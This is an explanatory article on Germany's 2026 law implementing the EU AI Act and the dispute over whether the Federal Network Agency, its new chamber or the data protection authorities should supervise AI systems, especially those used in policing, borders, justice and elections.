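# Germany's AI Act implementation law and the dispute over who should supervise it

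## What the AI Act required of Germany and what the law of 2026 decided

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state without being copied into national law, but Germany had to decide which public bodies would enforce it. It did so in the KI-MIG (KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz, roughly the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act), which took effect on 29 July 2026. The law made the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, "the Agency") the main supervisor. Germany's data protection authorities had wanted to supervise the most sensitive systems themselves, above all those in policing, border control, justice and elections.

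### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the danger they pose. It bans a few practices outright, including building a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or surveillance footage.

High-risk systems, the category below banned ones, are legal but carry extra duties. A system may be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift, or because it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Germany's KI-MIG refers to these headings by number when it divides up supervision. The company that develops a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document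 how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Those who use the system have fewer duties.

A third set of rules concerns transparency. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, for instance, generally has to label it.

Most of this was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that gives companies more time to meet the high-risk duties. The member states' governments voted to adopt it on 29 June 2026 (Rat der Europäischen Union, 2026, *Abstimmungsergebnis*).

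The AI Act borrows its method of enforcement, market surveillance, from product safety law. A market surveillance authority checks products that are already on the market or in use, rather than licensing every product before it goes on sale. It can act on its own initiative or after a complaint, demand documents and carry out tests. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company or order it to repair or withdraw the product. According to the *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the report of the Bundestag's digital committee on the bill, the authorities enforce the AI Act's bans, high-risk duties and transparency rules. They also check whether companies keep monitoring their systems after sale, and whether people get the explanation that Article 86 entitles them to when a high-risk system has played a part in a decision about them.

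Article 70 of the AI Act obliges each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. The notifying authority has the narrower job of approving and monitoring the testing bodies that assess certain systems before they go on sale. One of the market surveillance authorities must also serve as the single point of contact for the public and for the EU. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and Germany missed it by four days less than a year. Chancellor Friedrich Merz sent the government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), to parliament in March 2026. It still gave August 2025 as the deadline for member states to finish their legislation.

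### The authorities

The Agency is the federal regulator of the telecoms, energy, post and rail networks. Klaus Müller was its president while the law was being made. The government planned 43 additional posts for the Agency's work on AI, about ten of them for internal administration. The KI-MIG creates a three-member AI market surveillance chamber (the Chamber) inside the Agency and makes it responsible for the systems at the centre of the dispute.

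Germany divides data protection supervision between federal and state authorities. The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, who was Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider during the dispute, supervises federal bodies such as the Federal Police. Each of the sixteen states has its own authority for its ministries, police, schools and most private companies based there. Bavaria has two, one for public bodies and one for businesses. EU law requires all of these authorities to be independent of the governments they supervise. They coordinate through the Data Protection Conference (DSK), which publishes joint positions but has no enforcement powers.

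The law includes two other kinds of supervisor. One is BaFin, the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority, which oversees banks, insurers and securities firms. The other consists of the many bodies, a large share of them run by the states, that already check whether products such as medical devices or toys are safe.

### From the drafts to the law

The previous federal government's economics and justice ministries had prepared an implementing law, the KIMÜG, but it was never enacted. The next government gave the task to the new Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation. On 11 September 2025, after the deadline had passed, that ministry sent its own draft, the ministerial draft, to the states and to associations for comment. It proposed the Agency as the main supervisor. In October the Greens, in opposition, called on the government to speed up.

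The federal cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026 (Bitkom, 2026). Two days later the government sent it to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, and marked it as especially urgent. The Bundestag, the elected parliament, received it on 9 March and held the first reading on 20 March.

Three days later, on 23 March, the digital committee held a public hearing with ten experts. Three of them ran federal authorities with a stake in the outcome: Müller of the Agency; Specht-Riemenschneider, the Federal Commissioner; and Claudia Plattner, president of the Federal Office for Information Security. The others came from the federation of consumer organisations, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Bitkom, the German AI association, the appliedAI Institute and two academic institutions.

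The states gave their opinion on the bill on 27 March. Its first point concerned § 2, which divides the supervisory work (Bundesrat, 2026). The federal government forwarded the opinion to the Bundestag, with a reply, in a paper dated 1 April (Bundesregierung, 2026).

The digital committee voted on the bill on 10 June. The two governing groups, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD), voted for it. The far-right AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained, citing doubts about the Chamber's independence. The committee also adopted changes that the governing groups had proposed, with the Left in favour, the AfD against and the Greens abstaining. The government must now review the new supervisory structure within 18 months of the law taking effect and again within three years, and report to the Bundestag each time. The Agency keeps a non-public register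 of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. The bill had planned a coordination centre at the Agency mainly to provide help on request. The centre may now offer training and guidance unprompted, and it can set up a standing committee of federal and state authorities.

The committee made only minor changes to § 2. For example, it clarified that the Agency, not a financial supervisor, oversees insurance and investment brokers. The provisions on the Chamber and on state bodies passed as the cabinet had adopted them. CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted down a separate Green motion with 21 demands, including one to place the Chamber in a different institution.

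The Bundestag passed the amended bill the next evening, 11 June. The official Bundestag minutes (2026) record its adoption but give no count by party. According to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*, CDU/CSU and SPD voted for it, and the AfD, the Greens and the Left voted against. If that is right, the Left opposed the bill after abstaining the day before.

After the Bundestag passed the law, the Bundesrat could still call in the mediation committee, in which members of both chambers negotiate changes. The Bundesrat's digital committee recommended this in the *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), dated 26 June. It wanted the law fundamentally reworked because it objected to leaving so much of the supervision to the states. On 10 July the full chamber decided not to request mediation, as the one-sentence resolution in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche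 Intelligenz* (2026) records, and the mediation committee never took up the law.

The law is dated 22 July. The federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), published it on 28 July as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, and it entered into force the following day.

### Who supervises what

Under § 2 of the KI-MIG, the Agency is the market surveillance authority unless the law names another body. The law makes many exceptions, which depend on the product, the business activity or the level of government using the system. Five cases show how they work.

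BaFin is responsible for AI systems that are directly connected to a regulated financial activity and that a firm under its supervision sells, puts into service or uses. Lending is such an activity, so BaFin is responsible when a private bank uses AI to score loan applicants, even if the bank did not build the tool. The law applies this rule to 25 categories of firm, from banks and insurers to crypto-asset service providers and crowdfunding platforms. BaFin is also the authority for AI at the largest banks, even though the European Central Bank supervises them directly.

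If the same bank adds a tool that ranks job applicants, the Agency supervises that tool by default. Recruitment is also a high-risk use under Annex III, but hiring staff is not a regulated financial activity, so BaFin's exception does not apply. The bank therefore answers to two authorities for its two AI systems. When the law took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) listed systems for managing workers among its new responsibilities, along with systems used in education and critical infrastructure.

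In the third case, a manufacturer sells a medical device that uses AI to read X-ray images. For products in Annex I, Section A of the AI Act, the authorities already in charge of market surveillance under federal or state law also supervise the AI, so that manufacturers keep their existing contacts. For medical devices, these are mostly state authorities. Machinery used to be in the same section, but the Digital Omnibus moves it to another, under which the machinery rules themselves will cover AI. The Bundestag's committee therefore added a clause so that machinery inspectors can still ask the Agency's coordination centre for help.

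The Chamber supervises biometric systems, the first heading of Annex III, when they are used for law enforcement, border management, justice or democracy. It would therefore supervise a face recognition system that the Federal Police, which guards Germany's borders, railway stations and airports, used to identify suspects. If a private company ran such a system, the Agency would supervise it as usual. The Chamber is also responsible for all high-risk systems under the last three headings of the annex: law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

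The Chamber consists of the Agency's president, who chairs it, and the vice-presidents. It decides by simple majority, uses the Agency's staff and money, and under § 4 takes no instructions from anyone. It must report to the Bundestag every year, and the first report, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027. The Chamber checks whether the face recognition system meets the AI Act's requirements, but it does not review whether a particular order to use the system was lawful or how officers used it in an individual case.

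The supervisor changes again when a state police force uses the same software. When public bodies of the states sell, put into service or use AI systems, the authority designated by state law is responsible for market surveillance, and this rule expressly takes precedence over the Chamber's responsibility. Since policing is mainly a matter for the states, most police use of AI in Germany is likely to come under this provision. In principle, the Chamber and sixteen state authorities could all supervise identical software. A state may also delegate the supervision to the Agency. It is less clear who supervises the company that sold the software to both forces. The company is not a state body, which suggests the Chamber, but the provision on the states is worded broadly and refers to all cases in which their bodies use a system.

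The law makes two further exceptions. First, if the Agency suspects that a federal tax or customs authority is breaking the AI Act when administering taxes, the Agency may act only with the agreement of the Federal Ministry of Finance. If the two do not agree by a deadline the Agency sets, the ministry becomes responsible for the matter. Second, state authorities supervise broadcasters, publishers and other media providers when they use AI for journalism or advertising, with separate rules for the international broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

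The Agency accepts complaints about any breach of the AI Act, even if another market surveillance authority is responsible. In that case, it forwards the complaint and must tell the person who complained where it went.

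## The case for the Federal Network Agency and the limits set by federalism

Before it settled on the Agency, the digital ministry considered two simpler arrangements. A single authority could have supervised every AI system in Germany, if necessary under a treaty between the federation and the states, or the states could have done all the work themselves. In the reasons attached to its bill, the federal government rejected the single authority mainly because nobody could have created it before the EU's deadline, a weak reason given that the cabinet adopted the bill six months after that deadline. It rejected supervision by the states alone because it wanted the AI Act to mean the same thing throughout Germany. The government chose what it later called a "hybrid" approach, in which authorities that already supervise a product or an industry also supervise the AI in it, and the Agency takes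 over where no such authority exists.

### Familiar authorities and scarce experts

The government started from the premise that the AI Act is at its core product-safety law, enforced by a method that product inspectors already know. In its reply to the Bundesrat, it added that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the product that contains it. For example, whether a program that overlooks one tumour in a hundred is acceptable depends on what the device is for and whether a doctor looks at the same image. A medical device inspector is better placed to know this than an AI specialist.

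Companies were also supposed to benefit, because the authority a manufacturer already deals with becomes a "one-stop shop" for the product and its AI. The government said the affected industries had widely asked for this, but it also wrote in the bill that no single submission from an interest group had decisively shaped the text.

Germany had no existing product authority for most of the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment or education. The government expected a shortage of AI specialists, so it wanted one body to develop the necessary knowledge. It also planned to have the Agency enforce other EU digital laws, including the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products.

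Hesse supported the choice of the Federal Network Agency. In its comments on the ministerial draft, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, the Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation pointed to the Agency's experience with market surveillance and considered it more likely than the alternatives to interpret its role in a way that favours innovation. The ministry's support was conditional on the Agency hiring enough qualified people.

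The Bundesrat thought the hybrid created the duplication that the federal government wanted to avoid, because too many authorities would need AI expertise. It asked for the Agency to supervise AI in medical devices, toys and similar products too, which Article 74(3) of the AI Act permits under certain conditions. Failing that, it wanted the Agency to enforce at least the Act's bans across all sectors. Otherwise a toy inspector might have to decide whether a talking doll exploits children in a way that the Act forbids, and the states would have to build up expertise for such cases. The federal government refused both requests. It was concerned with how many authorities each company had to deal with, and if the Agency enforced the bans and the toy inspectorate everything else, the doll's manufacturer would answer to two authorities for one product.

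Banks were a harder case for the government because its own rule divides their supervision between BaFin and the Agency. The Bundesrat asked about AI that a bank uses for risk management or internal controls. Such a system affects lending only indirectly, but the AI Act's recitals mention the rules on risk management and corporate governance in explaining why financial supervisors should oversee AI. The Bundesrat therefore wanted BaFin to be responsible for all AI in the firms it supervises. The government replied that Article 74(6) of the Act requires a direct connection with financial services, and that BaFin should not have to become an expert on hiring software. It expected the authorities to settle borderline cases quickly. It gave credit scoring and recruitment as examples, but there was little doubt about either, and it did not say who would supervise the risk management system.

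A similar split can arise in a regulatory sandbox, where developers test a system under an authority's guidance. The Agency may run the sandbox while a state inspectorate remains responsible for the finished product. The Bundesrat warned that companies would face two authorities, because what happens in the sandbox can affect the later assessment of the product. The government relied on the authorities' duty to cooperate.

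### A coordination centre that cannot give orders

Because so many authorities apply the same regulation, section 5 of the KI-MIG creates a coordination and competence centre at the Agency to help keep their interpretations consistent. Inspectorates can ask the centre for expert help with difficult AI cases. The centre also works towards common answers to what the law calls horizontal questions, which arise whatever the product is, such as whether a piece of software counts as an AI system. It can bring in outside experts.

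The Agency's coordination centre has no power to instruct anyone. The federal government attributed this to the constitutional ban on mixed administration (*Mischverwaltung*), which requires federal and state authorities to carry out their own tasks and answer for their own decisions unless the constitution allows an exception. The Agency can therefore advise a state authority but cannot decide a case for it. If two states disagree about the same police software, the centre can bring their officials together but cannot impose a result.

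The Bundesrat wanted a firmer arrangement, which it called "one checks for all", where one authority would examine a system and the others would accept its findings. It asked the government to have the centre study how to make this binding. The government declined, again citing mixed administration, and said it had not conclusively examined whether the states could bind one another in this way. Such cooperation has some precedent, since a joint office of the states already approves the testing bodies for medical devices.

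The centre is also small. The federal government allowed it 6,400 working hours a year in the bill's cost tables, or about four full-time posts. The government conceded that the Agency's staff often have broad knowledge but do not specialise in particular fields of AI, so the centre would need outside experts. Hesse's Ministry for Digitalisation and Innovation welcomed the idea of the centre but doubted that it could supply the right expertise in time. Even if it did, the ministry noted, inspectors would still have to examine AI systems themselves and decide which were high-risk, so they would need more qualified staff. The Bundestag later amended the bill to let the centre offer training without waiting for a request. This meets part of the concern, but inspectors must still make the same decisions.

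### The remark about the data protection authorities

The government also considered giving the most sensitive systems to an already independent authority, such as the Federal Commissioner, but feared that companies and public bodies would not know whom to turn to and that the authorities would compete for the same few specialists. It also wrote that the data protection authorities "focus primarily on protecting fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation", and might therefore interpret the AI Act differently from the Agency. The digital ministry had already made the point about product experience in its September draft.

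This argument has some merit. Data protection law governs how organisations handle personal data, and its supervisors have rarely had to test products or order manufacturers to withdraw them. But the AI Act requires knowledge of both data protection and product regulation. On the first page of the same bill, the government listed the protection of fundamental rights among the Act's aims, alongside a single market for AI.

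Product inspectors, in turn, lack expertise in fundamental rights. The Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation pointed out that the authorities for medical devices would now have to protect these rights, which lie outside their field, and wanted the law to guarantee them support from the coordination centre. The government trusted those inspectors to learn with the centre's advice, but did not explain why data protection authorities could not learn product regulation in the same way.

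The data protection authorities answered the efficiency argument in the DSK's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), dated 10 October. A police force that uses face recognition processes personal data, so a data protection authority supervises it whoever enforces the AI Act, and choosing the Agency adds another supervisor. The DSK also demanded a final say on data protection questions that would be binding on the Agency.

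The ministerial draft had left open how market surveillance and data protection authorities would work together. The bill then required market surveillance authorities to involve data protection authorities whenever a case touches the latter's responsibilities, but it did not state whose view prevails. The federal government estimated that the Federal Commissioner would need 4.6 additional posts for this cooperation, at about €1 million a year, to cover regular meetings, joint guidance and difficult cases. That is slightly more staff than it planned for the entire coordination centre.

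The DSK's solution would also have left some overlap. A company that sold the same face recognition software to the Federal Police and to a chain of shops would have dealt with the Federal Commissioner for one customer and the Agency for the other.

### State police, schools and the Basic Law

Unlike the eventual law, the ministerial draft made the Agency responsible for AI in the states' public bodies, so a federal authority could have examined the software of a state police force or school. The DSK considered this a clear breach of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution.

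The ministry's argument begins with Article 30 of the Basic Law, which leaves the exercise of public powers to the states unless the Basic Law provides otherwise. Under Article 83, the states also generally carry out federal laws as their own affair. The ministry therefore needed an exception, and Article 87(3) allows the federation to set up a central authority, or give an existing one such as the Agency further tasks, but only in matters on which the federation may legislate. The ministry relied mainly on the federal power to make laws on the economy.

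That power is broad, but the DSK argued that it does not apply when a public body is not taking part in a market. Economic law would apply if a state police force developed software to sell, but software that the force develops for its own officers, or buys and uses, falls under police law, on which only the states may legislate. The same holds for a school authority and its teaching software. Because the federation cannot legislate on such non-market uses, Article 87(3) gives the Agency no role in them.

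In support of this, the DSK pointed out that the Agency would have to examine a state's police law in detail to judge whether that state's police may use face recognition to identify people in public. The DSK also argued that if the AI Act is product-safety law, as the government maintains, state authorities should enforce it, because they already enforce most product-safety law.

The argument is weakest where it treats rules on AI used by the police as police law. Many of the AI Act's duties, such as keeping a system's logs, are much the same for a police force as for a private company, and one could argue that they remain product rules whoever uses the system. But even the Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation, which generally supported the Agency, thought the constitution might limit federal supervision of AI in state tax offices, and noted that the draft law did not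 discuss the problem.

The government gave way before the bill reached the cabinet, and § 2(6) left the supervision of AI in state and municipal bodies to authorities designated by state law. The government argued that the states have a statehood of their own, so a federal authority may not supervise their public bodies. Unlike the DSK's reasoning, this argument also covers state bodies that sell software on the market. It allowed the government to keep economic law as the main basis for the rest of the KI-MIG.

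The data protection authorities prevailed on the constitutional point but did not secure the supervisory role. The DSK had asked the legislator to have them supervise the most sensitive systems at both federal and state level. Instead, § 2(6) lets each state choose its data protection authority or another body. For policing, justice and elections, the chosen body must meet the special requirements of Article 74(8) of the AI Act.

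### The states ask for central supervision

In its opinion of March 2026, the Bundesrat, which is made up of the state governments, complained about the division of supervision that resulted from the constitutional argument. The Agency and its Chamber would supervise only federal public bodies, leaving the states responsible for the far larger number of state and municipal ones. The Bundesrat expected unclear responsibilities, conflicting interpretations and repeated examinations of the same system at a time when specialists were scarce. It was particularly worried that police work could suffer if authorities took too long to agree.

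In its reply, the federal government accepted much of this diagnosis, including that conflicting assessments could create legal uncertainty and that delays could endanger police work. It proposed close coordination, with central support. The government had cited almost the same dangers as reasons to choose the Agency over the data protection authorities, but in this case the constitution ruled out that solution.

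Under a programme called KONSENS, one state develops tax software and all sixteen use it. The Bundesrat feared that up to sixteen authorities would assess the same AI tool and reach different conclusions, although tax law has to apply uniformly. It proposed that the authority in the state that developed the tool should decide for all sixteen, as long as the other states used it unchanged. German tax law already has a comparable rule for data protection. The government promised to examine the proposal.

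In its more ambitious proposal, the Bundesrat wanted § 2(6) to state that the federation and one or more states could agree by treaty to transfer this supervision to the Agency or another federal authority. It could cite an agreement of 4 December 2025, in which the chancellor and the heads of the state governments promised to pool technically demanding administrative work and named the AI Act as a suitable case. The government again replied that it was examining the proposal.

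A treaty might not be enough. If the states' statehood bars a federal authority from supervising their public bodies, their consent may not remove that obstacle. The Bundesrat suggested that amending the Basic Law would make sense. Parliament added neither the treaty clause nor the rule for tax software to § 2(6).

The states also wanted § 2(6) to take effect a year after the rest of the law, so that they could choose authorities, hire staff and change their own legislation. The federal government objected that the Agency would be responsible by default during that year, which would raise the same constitutional problem. The KI-MIG entered into force without this transition period.

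### The dispute over €33.1 million a year

The government expected the law to cost the states and municipalities €33.1 million a year, about twice the €15.9 million it expected for the federation. Of the €33.1 million, €26.1 million was for market surveillance, according to the bill's cost tables, which the government based on a survey of the states. That sum covered both working time equal to roughly 170 full-time posts and €13.2 million for equipment and other expenses. Another €5.2 million was for cooperation between authorities.

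The Bundesrat considered these figures unreliable. It said the states had answered the survey in October 2025 and January 2026 under deadlines too short for a sound estimate, and nobody yet knew how the supervision would work in practice. The states objected most to the one-off setup cost, which the government put at €28,000 for all the states and municipalities together. The government had planned a one-off €3 million for an IT system for the Agency alone.

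The Bundesregierung saw no concrete evidence that its figures were wrong. It said it had extrapolated from a survey of states that accounted for 76.5 per cent of all market surveillance by the states. This is a reasonable way to estimate costs for inspectors of toys or medical devices, whose existing workload gives some idea of what AI will add. It is much less reliable for § 2(6), which requires the states to supervise their own police forces, schools and offices for the first time. The cost tables have no separate entry for that task, and the accompanying explanation attributes the states' market surveillance costs to the existing product authorities. The true cost may therefore be higher, though the Bundesrat offered no estimate of its own.

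The Normenkontrollrat, an independent council that checks the cost estimates in federal bills, reviewed the bill in an opinion that the federal government attached to it. The council found the bill's cost estimate comprehensible and methodically sound but unusually uncertain, and urged the Federal Statistical Office to measure the real costs soon. It also recommended reviewing how Germany divides market surveillance and data protection between the federation and the states, because it saw a danger of fragmentation in both.

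The Bundesrat wanted the federation to pay, on the principle that whoever causes a cost should bear it. The Bundesregierung answered that the duty to supervise comes from the AI Act itself, and that under Article 104a of the Basic Law the federation and the states each pay for their own tasks. Since § 2(6) treats supervising state bodies as a state task, the states have to pay for it.

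## The case for the data protection authorities in policing, borders, justice and elections

Before the AI Act entered into force, the data protection authorities offered to supervise most AI in Germany. The DSK's position paper *Nationale Zuständigkeiten für die Verordnung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (3 May 2024) recommended making the Federal Commissioner and the state authorities the country's general market surveillance authorities. The only exceptions would have been fields with a specialised supervisor, such as vehicles, finance and critical infrastructure. The Federal Commissioner would have supervised AI products sold nationwide and represented Germany on the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate how they apply the Act. If a company or public body developed or used AI internally, its existing data protection authority would have supervised that AI.

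The DSK mainly argued, as it later did against the ministerial draft, that its members would be involved anyway, so giving them the role would have left most companies with one supervisor instead of two. The authorities also cited their independence, their experience with complaints and their established ways of agreeing on a common position, though they wanted extra resources for the work. They maintained that the AI Act had already made them the market surveillance authorities for law enforcement, border control, justice and elections.

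By September 2025 the state data protection authorities had given up their general claim. The previous governing coalition had already wanted the Agency to do most of the work, according to heise online's *AI regulation*. On 4 September the authorities protested against the digital ministry's draft in *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025). The draft had already appeared on netzpolitik.org, and the ministry formally sent it out a week later. The authorities conceded that they did not need to handle all market surveillance and claimed only the systems most sensitive for fundamental rights. This narrower claim was also legally stronger, because the AI Act limits whom a member state may appoint to supervise these systems.

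### What Article 74(8) allows

Article 74(8) sets the limit. For the kinds of system in policing, border control, justice and elections that the KI-MIG assigns to the Chamber, a member state must appoint one of two kinds of body. The first is a data protection authority responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or under the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data. The second is "any other authority" designated under the same conditions as those in Articles 41 to 44 of the Directive, which are meant to keep supervisors independent.

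The appointed body inspects systems already in use. Under Article 43(1) of the AI Act, it also assesses biometric systems for the police, immigration or asylum authorities before their first use, when an outside assessment is required.

Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, argued for the state authorities in September 2025 that the German legislature had no decision to make, because EU law had already given this supervision to the data protection authorities. Hamburg's commissioner gave the detailed reasoning in a statement of 30 September, attached to Hamburg's comments on the ministerial draft. The German, English and French versions of Article 74(8) all use the past participle "designated", from which the commissioner inferred that "any other authority" means a body that already supervises data protection in policing, since some member states have given this task to a separate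 institution. Germany has not, so on this reading only the data protection authorities qualify. The commissioner added that during the negotiations on the Act, law enforcement had obtained privileges only on condition that the existing supervisors took over market surveillance.

The DSK used much of the same material in its statement of 10 October but drew a more careful conclusion. It began with the wording, which ties market surveillance to data protection supervision. Like Hamburg's commissioner, it thought the "any other authority" clause was meant for countries with a separate supervisor for police data.

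The DSK next relied on recital 159, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Under this recital, limits on the market surveillance authorities' access to sensitive operational data should not affect the powers "conferred" on them by the Law Enforcement Directive. The DSK reasoned that these authorities must therefore already have such powers, and in Germany the data protection authorities have them.

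The DSK's remaining arguments were practical. It argued that the Agency would bring duplicate supervision and that the data protection authorities had already built up experience under the Directive. It concluded that the legislature *should* appoint its members, and it accused the ministry of wrongly passing up the "possibility" of doing so. Kamp had gone further and asserted an obligation.

The text supports the DSK's version. Article 74(8) already lets a state choose a data protection authority responsible under the Law Enforcement Directive, so a country with a separate supervisor for police data can appoint that supervisor. The words "any other authority" would add nothing if they referred only to such supervisors. The word "designated" does little to settle the question, since it can equally describe a body that a state designates now.

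Recital 159 is better evidence for the data protection authorities, but its last sentence deals separately with the disclosure of data to national data protection authorities, which suggests that the market surveillance authority may be a different body. A recital can also only help to interpret an article; it cannot remove an option from it. The arguments about experience and duplication are good reasons for choosing the data protection authorities, but they do not show that Germany had to choose them.

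Writing for the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research institute in Berlin, Braun, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) recommended the Federal Commissioner because of her expertise in fundamental rights. In *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, they accepted that the Act offers an alternative to the data protection authorities, but doubted that the EU legislature had meant a unit inside an existing agency.

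### Testing the Chamber against the Law Enforcement Directive

The German government used the "any other authority" clause and modelled the Chamber on the Agency's ruling chambers, the existing panels that decide regulatory cases. In the reasons for its bill (Bundestag paper 21/4594), the government said it had also considered making the whole Agency completely independent or creating an independent department within it. It preferred the Chamber after weighing the legal requirements against practicability. Article 74(8) does not provide for such a trade-off, so the Chamber has to meet the Directive's conditions even if they are inconvenient.

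The KI-MIG comes closest to the Directive's standard of independence in its rule on instructions. Article 42 of the Directive requires supervisors to act with complete independence, free from direct and indirect influence, and neither to seek nor to take instructions. Section 4(3) of the KI-MIG, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, repeats this almost word for word. The yearly report to the Bundestag gives parliament some insight into the Chamber's work but no power to direct it.

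The Chamber's independence is harder to secure because its members, the Agency's president and vice-presidents, keep their main jobs. The guarantee in § 4 covers their decisions in the Chamber, and the government would hardly have needed a special chamber if it had considered the whole Agency independent enough. The president might rule against the Federal Police and negotiate the Agency's budget with the federal government on the same day. Article 42 also bars members from any incompatible occupation, but it is unsettled whether running the Agency counts as one.

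Article 43 requires parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body to appoint each member of a supervisory authority through a transparent procedure, so government involvement is not a defect in itself. However, the Chamber's members hold their seats because they run a network regulator, and nobody selects them for this task.

**Qualifications.** Each member needs the qualifications, experience and skills for the job, particularly in protecting personal data, and Article 44 requires national law to specify the qualifications. Braun and colleagues found no such rule in the Agency's statute and suggested copying the existing German rule for the Federal Commissioner. Section 4 of the KI-MIG doesn't contain one either. The government could argue that an AI supervisor needs expertise in AI more than in data protection, but the law would then have to require AI expertise.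 Hamburg acknowledged that the Chamber's members were senior but noted that nobody had shown they had the necessary expertise.

Article 44 requires the law to set a term of at least four years, and Article 43 allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or when a member no longer meets the conditions for the office. The KI-MIG has no rule on either point, so the Chamber's members have only the protection that the general rules on the Agency's leadership give them. Because the Agency's president chairs the Chamber, removing the president also removes the Chamber's chair.

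Article 42 gives a supervisory authority the right to choose its own staff, who answer only to its members. The KI-MIG secures only the second part of this. The Chamber has a secretariat and can use the Agency's employees, who take orders only from the Chamber's members while they work for it, but the law does not give the Chamber posts of its own. Since the Agency's leaders are also the Chamber's members, they can probably assign whom they like, but the Agency will also need those employees for its other work.

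The Directive requires a separate, public annual budget, which may be part of the national budget. Under § 4(2), the Chamber can only draw on the Agency's money. Hamburg objected to this, as did Braun and colleagues. A separate line in the federal budget would largely meet the condition, but the KI-MIG does not require one.

Hamburg also objected under Article 41, which has supervisors monitor compliance with the Law Enforcement Directive and help to apply it consistently across Europe. The Chamber does neither and has no seat on the European Data Protection Board, where national data protection authorities coordinate. This objection is too broad. If a body had to supervise police data protection already, only data protection authorities could qualify, and the "any other authority" clause would again have no effect. It makes more sense to apply the conditions on independence, money and personnel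 to the new task. On that reading, the Chamber's clearest defects are the missing budget and qualification rules.

### The government's answer

In March 2026 the Bundesrat asked the government to examine whether it could set up the Chamber with the data protection authorities involved and in line with Articles 41 to 44. The Bundesrat wanted to prevent infringement proceedings, in which the European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice. The government replied in three sentences that it had already examined the question thoroughly, that the solution did not violate EU law, and that the completely independent Chamber met the conditions. The reply did not mention the separate budget or the members' qualifications, two points that independence from instructions does not settle.

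Opinions outside government were divided. The KI Bundesverband (2026), which represents German AI companies, welcomed the Chamber in principle as a specialised, technically competent supervisor that could give companies legal certainty. Pia Sombetzki (2026) of AlgorithmWatch wanted the data protection authorities involved instead. An expert at a Science Media Center briefing approved of the coordination centre at the Agency but thought the Chamber might breach EU law.

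The argument continued until the vote, according to the report of the Bundestag's digital committee. The Left objected that the same people would run the Chamber and the Agency, which in its view probably fell short of the independence the AI Act requires. The Greens proposed in an unsuccessful motion to place the Chamber in an independent body, following the requirements of Germany's law on digital services. They also asked for a study of whether one coordinating body, at a distance from the state, could supervise the AI Act together with other EU digital laws.

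Like the Commission, a company that receives an order from the Chamber could take the question to court. It could challenge the order before a German court by arguing that the wrong authority had issued it, and that court could then ask the Court of Justice what Article 74(8) means. If the Chamber did not meet the article's requirements, its earlier decisions might be open to challenge, so the government is also taking a risk with enforcement.

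### The Federal Commissioner's different approach

Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the Federal Commissioner (BfDI), would have gained most at the federal level from the DSK's demand. Yet by the hearing of March 2026 she was concentrating on how the authorities would work together. In her written statement, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), she noted that the AI Act uses the high independence of data protection supervision as its benchmark for sensitive systems, but she did not ask parliament to transfer the Chamber's work to her.

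Instead she proposed a procedure for cases where the two fields of law overlap. These arise mainly under Article 79 of the AI Act, which lets authorities act against systems that pose a risk, and Article 82, which covers systems that pose a risk despite complying with the Act. For ordinary cases, the data protection authorities would issue and update binding guidance, which the market surveillance authorities would apply themselves. For complex cases that the guidance did not fit, the market surveillance authority would have to obtain an assessment from the responsible data protection authority and take it into account.

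Suppose the Chamber examines face recognition software used by the Federal Police and suspects that the developer had no right to use some of the training pictures. If the guidance covers such pictures, the Chamber can apply it without consulting the Federal Commissioner. If the case is unusual, the Commissioner assesses the data protection question and the Chamber decides what to do about the software. This would be quicker than consulting her every time, and would make the two bodies less likely to contradict each other.

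The statement relied on the Court of Justice's judgment of 4 July 2023 in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). Germany's competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, had prohibited Facebook's owner from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. To show that the company was abusing its market power, the office had examined whether it complied with the GDPR, which data protection authorities are responsible for enforcing. The Court allowed this, but held that the duty of loyal cooperation in the EU treaties binds national authorities in such cases.

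The competition authority must first find out whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the conduct. If so, it may not depart from that ruling on data protection, but it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If it has doubts, or if an investigation is under way, it must consult the data protection authority and may have to wait for a decision. If the data protection authority does not answer within a reasonable time, the competition authority can proceed.

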